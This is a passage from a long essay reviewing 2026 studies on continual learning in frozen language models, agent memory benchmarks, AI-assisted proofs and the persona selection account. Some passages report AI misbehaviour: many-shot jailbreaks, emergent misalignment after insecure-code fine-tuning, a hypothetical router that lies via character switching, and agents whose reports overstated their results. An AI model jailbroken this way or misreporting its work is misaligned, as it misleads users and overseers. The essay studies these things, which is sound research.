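Under this rule, a model that gets a problem right only 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of being counted as solving it. The rule is good for detecting a weak ability but shows little about how reliable that ability is.

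In one problem that talkie solved, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The task was to write the function that decodes it. If we number the letters from 0 for "a" to 25 for "z", the two functions are

$$\text{encode}(n)=(n+5)\bmod 26,\qquad \text{decode}(n)=(n-5)\bmod 26$$

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, which brings the count back to "a" after "z". The letter "x" is number 23. Adding 5 gives 28, the remainder is 2, and the encoded letter is "c". To decode it, one subtracts 5 from 2, which gives −3, and going round the alphabet turns this into 23, or "x" again. talkie reproduced the line of code from the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus.

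Levine and colleagues say that this "suggests an understanding of inverse functions". It may, but I think the understanding is more limited than that phrase implies.

Shift ciphers are ancient, and talkie's training text probably explained how to undo one. The prompt also described the task in plain English. That left talkie to connect undoing a shift with one symbol in a line of unfamiliar notation. With 100 attempts and automatic marking, a model that mostly copied the line with slight variations would also occasionally make the right change by chance.

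There was also some luck in this, because talkie could not have learned from pre-1931 text how Python handles the remainder of a negative number. In Python, the remainder of −3 on division by 26 is 23, so changing the sign is enough. In C, the remainder would be −3, and the same edit would decode "c" as a punctuation mark.

All of the correct programs were either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt. Models trained on the old text improved slowly with size. The models trained on web text did far better, which is unsurprising because the web contains a lot of code.

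The old text was also of poor quality. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that text from conventional scanning software gave only 30 percent of the learning efficiency of the same text transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. So talkie is weak at Python partly because it learned from garbled text. A model trained on clean web text with the code removed would better test whether examples in context can teach programming.

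Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at GPT-3's level in the summer of 2026, and estimated that there is enough old text to train one at GPT-3.5's level. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its type. The evidence for a trend with model size therefore comes from models with up to 13 billion weights.

### Einstein's evidence without Einstein

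Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In his project Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla tries something similar by giving a model trained on text from before 1900 the observations behind relativity and quantum theory.

The project used both prompting and further training, but only the prompting is evidence of what a frozen model can do. Separating their effects requires showing the model the same observations before and after the further training. If the model answers well only after the further training, the change in its weights made the difference.

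The choice of observations also reveals part of the answer. A physicist in 1900 had thousands of results to consider and didn't know which few would overturn the theory, but someone writing a prompt today does. If a model reads a short list of the right experiments and proposes that light energy comes in packets, that is interesting, but the model didn't have to notice that those experiments belong together.

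### Mathematics above Grade 5

LittleLearner comes closer to Byrnes's thought experiment, because its training text leaves out a body of connected concepts and most of what depends on them. Li and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems matched to the American curriculum. In the main in-context experiment, they put three worked examples before each question. They wrote the solutions by hand, in the style of a pupil explaining each step, and compared them with terser versions. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved.

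| What the context held | Up to Grade 5 | Above Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 34.0 | 6.0 |
| Examples worked in full sentences | 36.8 | 5.9 |
| Examples worked in equations only | 17.0 | 1.6 |
| Examples with answers but no working | 9.2 | 0.2 |

The best examples helped slightly with familiar mathematics and not at all with the rest. The model did learn from them how much to write. Its answers averaged 352 characters when it saw only the question and 41 after examples that showed no working. Copying the short format made it leave out written steps that it needed.

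Li and colleagues also tried explanations instead of examples. One showed how to divide 3,432 by 12, digit by digit, in words a Grade 5 pupil would know. The explanations changed neither the model's answers nor its scores.

This result supports Byrnes less than it seems to, for three reasons. First, the model was poor at in-context learning even on subjects it had been trained on, where the best examples raised its score by less than three percentage points and the others lowered it substantially. If a model ignores an explanation of long division, its failure to learn algebra from an explanation is weak evidence that algebra can't be learned that way. Li and colleagues warn that in-context learning may be weaker in models of this size than in frontier models.

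The problems were also hard for models trained on the material. In a side experiment with 2-billion-weight models, the one trained on unfiltered text solved only 4.6 percent of the problems above Grade 5. Splitting numbers into single digits raised its score to 10.3 percent and the filtered model's from 1.1 to 1.8 percent. Because even a model trained on the material scores so low, the test can reveal little in-context learning.

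Finally, the description of the examples is unclear. The main text says there were three for every curriculum standard, but an appendix describes the handwritten solutions as covering 43 elementary standards. If the harder questions came with elementary examples, the flat score is unsurprising.

The evidence that LittleLearner lacked the ability from the start is much firmer. Li and colleagues gave it no examples and let it try each problem up to 1,024 times, but its score barely rose after the first hundred or so attempts. They also trained versions with 0.6 and 1.3 billion weights. The larger models did better on Grade 6 and 7 problems, which overlap with elementary arithmetic, but all three sizes scored very low on Grade 8 problems.

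### When the weights may change

If Byrnes is right, the same models should do much better once training can alter their weights. This seems to be true of talkie. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm reports fine-tuning it on 100,000 recorded attempts at repairing software. On a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source Python projects, the fine-tuned talkie fixed 4.48 percent of the bugs, or about 20 out of 446. Its web-trained twin fixed 5.75 percent after the same fine-tuning, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in the scores.

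Both scores are low, but repairing a real program is much harder than changing a plus sign. The large gap between models trained on old and modern text had almost closed. The comparison between context and weights isn't fair, however, because the context held a few short functions while the fine-tuning used 100,000 long examples. Some of the apparent advantage of changing the weights may come from having more to learn from.

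A model with a gap in its training can also fill that gap quickly when training on the subject resumes. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-weight model trained on text from which 97 percent of the documents about Rust, a programming language, had been removed. After the researchers restored the documents, the model caught up halfway with an unfiltered one using only a few percent of the Rust text that a model needs when it learns from the start. Apparently, most of what a model needs to learn Rust can come from text about other subjects. That is mildly encouraging for learning from context too, because a capable model has less left to learn, but these gains came from training.

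In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested a much smaller conceptual step. They trained models of up to 124 million weights on sums such as "4+9-8+8=13", with no zero among the numbers being added or subtracted and no answer equal to zero. The symbol 0 still appeared inside answers such as 10. The models failed on problems like "2+6+0", but succeeded when the researchers held out a different digit in the same way. Training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero substantially improved the models' performance. Earlier training on ordinary English, with the mathematics removed, roughly halved the number of examples the models needed.

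Zeng and colleagues' models had no explanation of zero to read, so the study tested whether they could discover the concept, not whether they could learn it from a text. Their failure does show that a model can lack a concept even when the symbol for it is familiar.

LittleLearner complicates Byrnes's argument. Li and colleagues trained it further with reinforcement learning, using questions from all grades, but it improved only modestly on those above Grade 5, while the unfiltered model gained considerably more. LittleLearner's weights could change during this training, so fixed weights can't be the whole reason for its difficulties. The training method probably matters too. The researchers kept adjusting the pool of questions to those that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so it never practised on problems that it always got wrong. This kind of reinforcement learning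 strengthens solutions that a model sometimes finds, whereas a textbook can supply solutions that it would never have found.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of these studies gave a strong model a whole textbook on a subject missing from its training. The decisive experiment would do that, with a model large enough to learn well from context. The researchers would first have to confirm this ability on subjects the model already knows something about, since LittleLearner would have failed that check.

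Linear algebra is an inconvenient subject to remove because statistics, quantum mechanics and machine learning all depend on it, and removing them as well would leave a model ignorant of much of modern science. A field such as knot theory, which has a long chain of concepts but is little used in other fields, would be easier to remove cleanly. The filtering needn't take much computation. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1 percent of the computation that went into training. Most of the computation would go into training a large model twice, once without the field and once with it.

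The researchers would test the holdout model both with the textbook in its context and its weights fixed, and after fine-tuning on the textbook, with the book no longer in context. The unfiltered model would show what score is possible, and students with the same book would provide a human comparison. Some questions would require facts from the book, and others its methods. The most important questions would require combining several of the book's concepts to reach results it doesn't contain.

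| Textbook in context | Textbook trained into the weights | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on new results | Succeeds | Byrnes is right about this field |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fixed weights are not the obstacle |
| Succeeds | Fails | Context teaches better than fine-tuning on one book |
| Fails | Fails | No verdict, because the model or the book may be inadequate |

Experimenters should also vary how much the holdout model can write before it answers, from nothing to millions of tokens. If Byrnes is right, extra writing should do little to improve scores on the hardest questions, whereas if Alex is right, scores should keep rising as the model writes more.

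## Learning during long tasks through reasoning, notes and memory

Ordinary frozen models already write millions of tokens during long tasks, though nobody has yet given a holdout model a textbook and that many tokens to work through it. Developers run ordinary models as *agents*, using software that carries out the actions a model writes down, such as running a program or searching a database, and adds the results to its context. In August 2026 a team of agents worked on one mathematical proof for eleven days. A frozen agent can keep what it learns along the way only in its context or in files it can reopen.

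### Forty questions about one database

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, asked agents 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews with deliberately cryptic labels. A column called "vrf" marks verified purchases, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores more the fewer it needs. For each question it goes through a loop:

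1. The model reads the question and writes a query.
2. Software runs the query and adds the result to the context.
3. The model reads the result, reasons in writing about what it means, and either writes another query or answers.
4. Software adds the feedback and the next question.

Suppose a model is answering a series of questions about a table and calculates an average headphone price of 4,999. Because that price is implausible, the model can look at a few rows and write "electronics prices are in cents". At the tenth question, it reads that note instead of checking the rows again.

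When the context fills up, some software *compacts* it by replacing the older part with a summary. Other systems have the model keep a notepad, or store short memories and fetch the ones that look relevant to the current step. In each case the model later gets the note's text, but not the cached results from when it first read the evidence. If the note doesn't say how the model knew the prices were in cents, the model can't recover the reason.

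Halfway through the 40 questions, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so the agent has to notice that some of what it has learned is now wrong.

### How notes go wrong

Another task consists of 120 hands of two-player poker against opponents with fixed habits. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, won about 317 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) when it played each hand with no memory of the others. It won 340 with the full history in its context, but only 115 with just its own notes, almost two-thirds less than with no memory.

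One plausible reason is that the opponent changes several times. The first calls every bet, so "never bluff" is good advice for the first 20 hands. A later opponent folds too easily, so following the same advice loses money. A full history at least shows which opponent the lesson came from.

Agents also draw firm conclusions from little evidence. In a task about forecasting furniture sales, one agent decided it had predicted too many sales of a king bed in New York and wrote a flat forecast of about 230 a year. A round later, it decided it had predicted too few and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. Its overall score had moved only from 0.945 to 0.936 and covered 75 forecasts, so the agent couldn't tell from the score alone which one was wrong. Asawa and colleagues attribute the reversal to the agent giving its latest observation more weight than its longer-term view of New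 York demand.

In a third kind of failure, an agent sees relevant evidence but doesn't connect it with the question. This resembles the "inert" maps that Lepori and colleagues found. One agent had to estimate survival rates for 36 groups of patients from a series of 20 clinical studies, each of which measured only some of the variables that define the groups. The fifteenth study lacked variables needed for 28 of the groups, though earlier studies had covered them. The agent dismissed those groups as belonging to "a different study schema", gave all 28 the same three numbers, and scored 0.005.

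Keeping everything avoids bad summaries, but the model then has to find the right line in a very long text. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) cites Paulsen's finding that models with 128,000-token contexts used only about 20,000 tokens effectively. Scores on CL-bench likewise fell as the supplied text grew. Current contexts are larger, but fitting more text into a context doesn't guarantee that the model uses it well. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), the practical result is that agents repeat the same errors and struggle with outdated information.

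### Measuring what experience adds

A high score at the end of a long task doesn't show that an agent learned anything, because a strong model might have scored just as well at the start. Continual Learning Bench therefore runs every system twice. One version carries its experience from problem to problem, and the other starts afresh each time. The *gain* is the difference between their average scores, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

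$$\text{gain}=\frac{\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

In furniture forecasting, where a perfect score is 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.43 without experience and 0.83 with its full history. This increase of 0.40 is about 70 percent of the 0.57 that was possible.

The six tasks cover software repair, radio signals, disease studies, database queries, poker and sales. The problems within each task share a hidden structure that the agent can discover, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of an opponent. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each task.

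The June 2026 paper compared twelve systems. The simplest kept the entire history in the context. Others used a notepad that the model updated itself, Mem0 (which extracts memories and fetches the ten most relevant), or ACE (which maintains a playbook of lessons). The table gives percentages for a selection of systems, taken from the paper and from Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard in late November. Reward is scaled so that 0 is the performance of GPT-5.4 without experience and 100 is the maximum.

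| System | Model | Reward, June | Gain, June | Reward, Nov. | Gain, Nov. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 19.6 | 24.1 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | 18.5 | 24.1 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 14.8 | 22.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 19.5 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 13.2 | 18.2 |
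| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 7.7 |

The leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems in November, so there are no scores for the models that have since replaced these.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. This holds for reward, but for gain it depends on the memory system. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as full history in June and more in November, although the margins of error (6 to 9 points in June) are too wide to separate them. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the researchers ran the version without experience only once per task. The evidence against ACE is clearer. It cost about \$63 per run, twice as much as full history with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on the radio task its playbook added almost nothing to the score of an agent with no memory.

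The gain alone can be misleading. In the clinical studies, the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain of any system but also the lowest score. Its gain was large because its score without experience was even lower.

Notes did have an advantage at the start of a new phase of a task, such as when the opponent changed or the database was reorganised. The agent had no feedback on the new phase yet and could rely only on older lessons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over more at these points than any other system. GPT-5.4 with full history carried over almost nothing and gained mostly by adapting quickly once feedback arrived.

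### Head starts for newer agents

Two tests from the autumn of 2026 used more recent models. *Continual Learning Exam* consists of 120 professional assignments, each with five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7 percent of the levels overall and all five levels in 23.3 percent of the assignments.

A failure at level 2 also costs levels 3, 4 and 5, which makes the score look worse than the underlying performance. If an agent passed each level it reached with probability $p$, its expected score would be

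$$\frac{p+p^2+p^3+p^4+p^5}{5}$$

which comes to 47.7 percent when $p$ is about 0.76. At that rate it would finish 26 percent of the assignments, slightly more than it really did. So there is no sign that later levels became easier as experience built up, though they may also have been harder. Feedback and a second attempt raised completion by a median of 5.3 points across 17 systems. That measures the value of a correction, and the exam had no version without memory to show what the carried-over experience was worth.

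Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, did include that comparison. Their agents built prediction models for a series of three to five related datasets, with half an hour for each. One version of each agent kept its conversation, code and results from the earlier datasets, while the other started each dataset from nothing. The table's second column compares the two versions by their best score so far, averaged over the half hour, so finding good solutions sooner raises the score. The third compares the solutions the agents finally chose. Scores run from 0 to 100.

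| Model | Gain over the half hour | Gain in the final solution |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience helped every agent to get going. After a quarter of the time, the agents with a history led by 24 points on average, but at the deadline they led by 1.2. Kimi K3 reached its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner with a history. If that solution scores around 70, the time saved is worth

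$$70\times\frac{9.2}{30}\approx 21$$

points, which is its whole gain. Once Qin and colleagues adjusted for how soon the first solution came and how good it was, no agent kept an advantage. The history supplied reusable code and a sensible starting point, and the agents didn't become better at research after that.

They also tested written lessons separately. Each agent started afresh on a series of energy forecasts but could read cards on which it had summarised earlier experiments, or cards from an unrelated series. Three of the four models found better first solutions with relevant cards than with irrelevant ones, but they then improved more slowly. Very specific cards led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model.

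These runs were short, and most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. On the artificial datasets, four of the five models gained a larger advantage from having a history on later tasks than on the first, so a series of hundreds of tasks might show a larger one. The strongest models also had less room to improve because they already did well without a history.

### The frozen novice

Xu and colleagues argued in April 2026 that agents like these aren't learning in the full sense. They compare an agent's memory to a diary, which helps its owner only when opened at the right page, unlike a lesson the owner has absorbed and can use anywhere. However many notes an agent accumulates, the model reading them on day 100 is the same as on day 1 ($\theta_t=\theta_0$). They call this the "frozen novice" problem.

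The name comes from research on expertise. Physics novices group problems by visible features, such as an inclined plane, while experts group them by principle, such as conservation of energy. Xu and colleagues argue that going from novice to expert requires lasting changes in the brain, and that an agent with fixed weights has no equivalent.

An ability that depends on notes disappears, almost by definition, when the notes are removed. Since a working agent normally keeps its notes, it matters more whether relying on them limits what the agent can do. The paper has a theorem about this.

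Imagine a hospital that uses $k$ drugs and has its own rule for which pairs need extra monitoring. There are $N=k(k-1)/2$ pairs. An agent has stored $n$ of them with the right answers, and it gets those right by looking them up. The theorem's main assumption is that on all the other pairs its accuracy is at most some number $\bar\alpha$ below 1, whatever stored examples it reads. Its overall accuracy is then at most

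$$\frac{n}{N}+\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\bar\alpha$$

To reach a target accuracy of $1-\delta$, it must therefore have stored at least

$$n\ge\frac{1-\delta-\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}\,N$$

With 100 drugs there are 4,950 pairs. If the agent gets 60 percent of unfamiliar pairs right and the hospital wants 90 percent overall, the agent needs examples of three-quarters of the pairs, or 3,713. With 200 drugs it needs 14,925. The number of examples grows with the square of the number of drugs. For a suitable learner with adjustable weights, the number depends instead on how complicated the rule is, so it may need far fewer examples to learn a simple rule.

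The strongest reply, which Xu and colleagues raise themselves, is that a frozen model can work out the rule from the examples. For instance, the hospital might give each drug a risk score and monitor a pair when the scores add up to more than 6. A model that spots this can write down the rule and 100 scores, which is enough to classify all 4,950 pairs. The ceiling $\bar\alpha$ then rises to nearly 1, and Xu and colleagues accept that the theorem no longer gives a lower bound.

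So the theorem doesn't settle the main dispute between Byrnes and Alex, which is whether there is a ceiling on how far a frozen model can generalise. It shows only what follows if there is one. The comparison also favours learning by weight updates, because it assumes a learner that reliably finds a good rule, and real fine-tuning often doesn't find one. For example, Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model couldn't reverse a fact that the same model reversed easily when the fact was in its context.

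Xu and colleagues propose a way to test this disagreement. An agent would learn a field's concepts one at a time over many sessions, then be tested on combinations it hasn't seen. They would compare stored cases, written rules, weight updates, and a mixture of cases and updates, all with the same base model and the same amount of computation. If the versions with frozen weights performed as well as the others in some field, that would refute their claim about performance in that field. They acknowledge that nobody has run this test on a frontier model.

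### Moving experience into the weights

Several methods would give an agent what Xu and colleagues want. In *test-time training*, software builds a small training exercise from the text the model is reading and uses it to adjust some of the model's weights or a trainable memory. Doc-to-LoRA, a shortcut of the kind mishka raised in reply to Byrnes, uses a second network to turn a document into a weight change. With SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), the model writes its own training material about what it has read and is then fine-tuned on it. After any of these, the new information can influence even the lowest layers and takes up no room in the context, and the model can use it without having to open the right note.

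Changes to weights are also harder to inspect and undo than changes to notes. One can delete a false note, but it's difficult to remove a false belief from weights without disturbing something else. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping recent, private and fast-changing information in notes, and moving a lesson into the weights only after it has passed checks. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes weights, so their results don't show whether such a method would have beaten full history.

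### Eleven days in August

Benchmarks alone suggest that agents with fixed weights benefit only modestly from experience, but the mathematical results of 2026 are harder to reconcile with such a small benefit.

In August, a team at Anthropic gave agents running Claude the task of writing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor proved in the 1990s, says that $x^n+y^n=z^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents finished in eleven days, with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

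The agents' shared memory was a graph in which each entry was a theorem, linked to the theorems its proof relied on. Before anyone worked on an entry, other agents usually checked that it was true as stated. Once Lean accepted a proof, every agent could use that theorem without going through the proof again.

This run seriously challenges the idea that a model's notes only give it more text to consult. On the tenth day, one agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to finish a step that another had estimated would take weeks. It explained that a proof it had written earlier in the run "already contained the hard representation theory in disguise". Earlier work sped up later work, as continual learning is supposed to do, and the log records no training during those days. However, Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they may not be representative.

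The graph avoided the failures that ruined notes elsewhere because something outside the model checked its entries. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma. Before anyone had built on it, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. The agent forecasting bed sales had no such check, and its wrong conclusions went straight into the next forecast.

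The project doesn't show that a frozen model can learn a field from scratch. The agents followed a known proof, and their reasoning is full of partly recalled theorems and page references from the literature, so the concepts were already in the weights.

### New results, and what went into them

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on one line. These points determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Earlier in 2026, mathematicians could prove that at least 41.6 percent of these points lie on the line. An unreleased research version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent, as Anthropic reported in an August post about the zeta function.

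This is the best documented of the new results. A staff member who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the whole hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas all failed. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. The staff member mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, or about 77,000 pages at Anthropic's usual conversion. A million-token context holds only a small part of that, so the agents must have passed on their findings through summaries, messages and files.

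The model's weights probably didn't change between the two sessions, since both took place in Claude Code, an ordinary tool for programmers, but Anthropic doesn't say. The proof combines recent work by Aryan and by Baluyot and colleagues with a paper that Bombieri published in 2000. Anthropic singles out one bold step, which was to treat together two parts of a mathematical space that one might have separated. This is a new idea within number theory, but it is built from concepts that number theorists already had.

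Three months later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself that he had found with Claude. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed it the next day. According to his account, as reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is far more important than the August result, but it is weaker evidence about frozen models, because the person guiding the search was learning throughout and could carry insights from one session to the next.

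It isn't known whether the proof needed new concepts. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper to explain them. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length of the written version as 60,000 pages. Lean can confirm that every step follows, but it can't identify which of the thousands of definitions are important new ideas. The proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, may be more informative, since human experts have unpacked it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

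A famous problem can also be solved without new theory. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a certain kind of function can be reversed. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the counterexample is a function in three dimensions that sends several inputs to the same output and fits in a single social media post. It was very hard to find, but anyone who knows the old definitions can check it.

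The companies could settle some of this by describing their methods. Claude's August result came from an unreleased model. So did OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem on the motion of fluids, as Willison points out in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Outsiders can check these proofs, but they can't rerun the work with weights they know to be fixed.

These results show that models can do original mathematics by only reasoning and taking notes, unless the companies were secretly retraining them as they worked. The results don't refute Byrnes's narrower prediction, which is about a field missing from the weights, because the models' weights already contained knowledge of number theory and algebra.

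### A training method that models failed to invent

Models also know the field of AI research well, but their record there is much weaker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results.

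Alpöge also used Claude Fable 5 for the Jacobian counterexample, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The difference in feedback is a better one. A proposed counterexample either works or doesn't, and Lean rejects faulty proofs. An experiment on a training method gives a noisy result, and if the model records an overly optimistic interpretation in its notes, that can mislead its later work. Qin and colleagues saw this on a smaller scale when agents found a good solution early and then replaced it because of unreliable evidence.

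Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task without fully solving it. They already knew of the human method from their training, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from greater skill rather than this prior knowledge. The study also covers only one invention and didn't test models whose weights could change as they worked, so it can't show that fixed weights caused the failure.

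## How context selects the character a model plays

When an agent rereads its notes, it takes in their tone as well as their facts. The notes might sound like a careful engineer or a boastful salesman, and a text predictor can infer what kind of person wrote them and continue in the same voice.

### From simulators to persona selection

Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models routinely infer who is writing, because this helps them predict the text. In the same year, a forum writer called janus compared the network to the laws of physics in the essay "Simulators". The laws have no aims, but creatures with aims can exist under them. Similarly, a network can run a character without having the character's goals.

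Murray Shanahan and colleagues applied this picture to chatbots in 2023, describing them as playing a role. A chatbot that offers to think of an object for a game of twenty questions hasn't settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. In the same way, several characters can remain possible until the text rules them out.

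In February 2026, Marks and colleagues combined these ideas, which they did not present as original, into the *persona selection model*. They hold that a network learns many characters in pretraining, along with how likely each one is, and that post-training shifts these probabilities. When a developer rewards a reply to a question, characters who would have replied that way become more likely and the rest less likely. Post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants rather than a single one, and the text of each conversation narrows the range further.

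The account explains why many-shot jailbreaks work. A user fills the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and each one is further evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the character explains all of a model's behaviour, or that post-training teaches nothing new.

### Evidence from training, behaviour and internal states

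Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study, *人工知能* ("Artificial intelligence"), the fine-tuned version of GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0 percent for the original model.

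According to the persona account, training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program without mentioning it may well be malicious, but if the user asked for insecure code, writing it only shows obedience. This fits the control experiments. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that insecure code framed as educational didn't cause misalignment. The account also fits a result in which a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds then claimed that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

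One critic objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory would also have seemed to fit a model that stayed benign. Marks replied that the training examples don't look careless. He estimated that about a sixth of them include an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. He added that the theory only requires malice to become more likely than before. The critic conceded that the bird names are harder to explain away.

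The objection still has some merit, because many results would fit a theory that predicts only the direction of a change. Predicting results in advance is a better test. The theory implies that an assistant will behave like the AI characters in its pretraining text. Tice and colleagues found that extra descriptions of badly behaved AI made the finished assistant behave worse, while descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Marks and colleagues had finished their first draft before that paper came out.

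Some odd behaviour also makes sense if the network draws on human characters. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It's hard to see why any developer would have rewarded such claims. When Anthropic's researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a cliché in stories about dangerous AI.

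Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o that becomes more active with emergent misalignment. The same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the misaligned behaviour more common, and weakening it made the behaviour less common. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could detect emotional content in base models as accurately as in their post-trained versions, which suggests that post-training reuses existing representations. Marks and colleagues note that reused patterns may be easier to interpret than new ones, which could bias the evidence. In one study they cite, fewer than 1 percent of the patterns examined were specific to the post-trained model.

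### Whose aims are they?

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the system might also be pursuing goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this without choosing between them.

On the *operating system* view, the network only runs the simulation, and any aims belong to the characters in it. On the opposite view, the network is a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask. The network has alien goals of its own and could stop playing the Assistant. The *router* view falls between these two. On this view, the network acquires some simple machinery for switching characters. For example, if a developer trained a model to keep users engaged, the network might learn to try another character whenever the user seemed bored. The system as a whole would then be pursuing engagement even though none of its characters had that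 aim.

If a router selects which character a network plays, the network's answers could be deceptive even though none of its characters is lying. Suppose the network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the network to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, so a search for signs of a lying character might find nothing.

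Marks and colleagues also tested models with an imaginary coin flip. A user's message asks for a dice probability if the coin lands heads and a plan to poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model continues the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The preference for the more agreeable task held across many variants of the prompt, whereas the base model typically gave each outcome a probability near 50 percent.

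Here the Assistant's preferences affected text the model wrote as the user, which rules out the view that a post-trained model is a neutral predictor with a new default character. The result doesn't distinguish between the other views. The network may have acquired the preferences itself, it may have learned to predict stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants, or the character's traits may carry over into other text. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a cat poem without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model would. This counts against strong versions of the shoggoth view, since a hidden agent with steady goals would presumably have acted differently.

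*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the theory correctly predicts how easily training can select for human ideas such as "helpful", but argues that it is an incomplete model of current and future AI, and therefore a risky basis for making superintelligence safe. Another critic said the theory was one or two years behind the best current thinking and fit poorly with models that have had extensive character training. A further worry is that heavy reinforcement learning could gradually distort the Assistant until it resembles no one in the training text.

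Marks and colleagues agree that larger-scale post-training could weaken their account. They had not noticed this in 2025, when post-training grew a lot, but they present that as an impression, not a measurement. Researchers can test the narrower claim, that context moves a model from one character to another, without first settling whether more post-training weakens the account.

### A character that starts at one in a thousand

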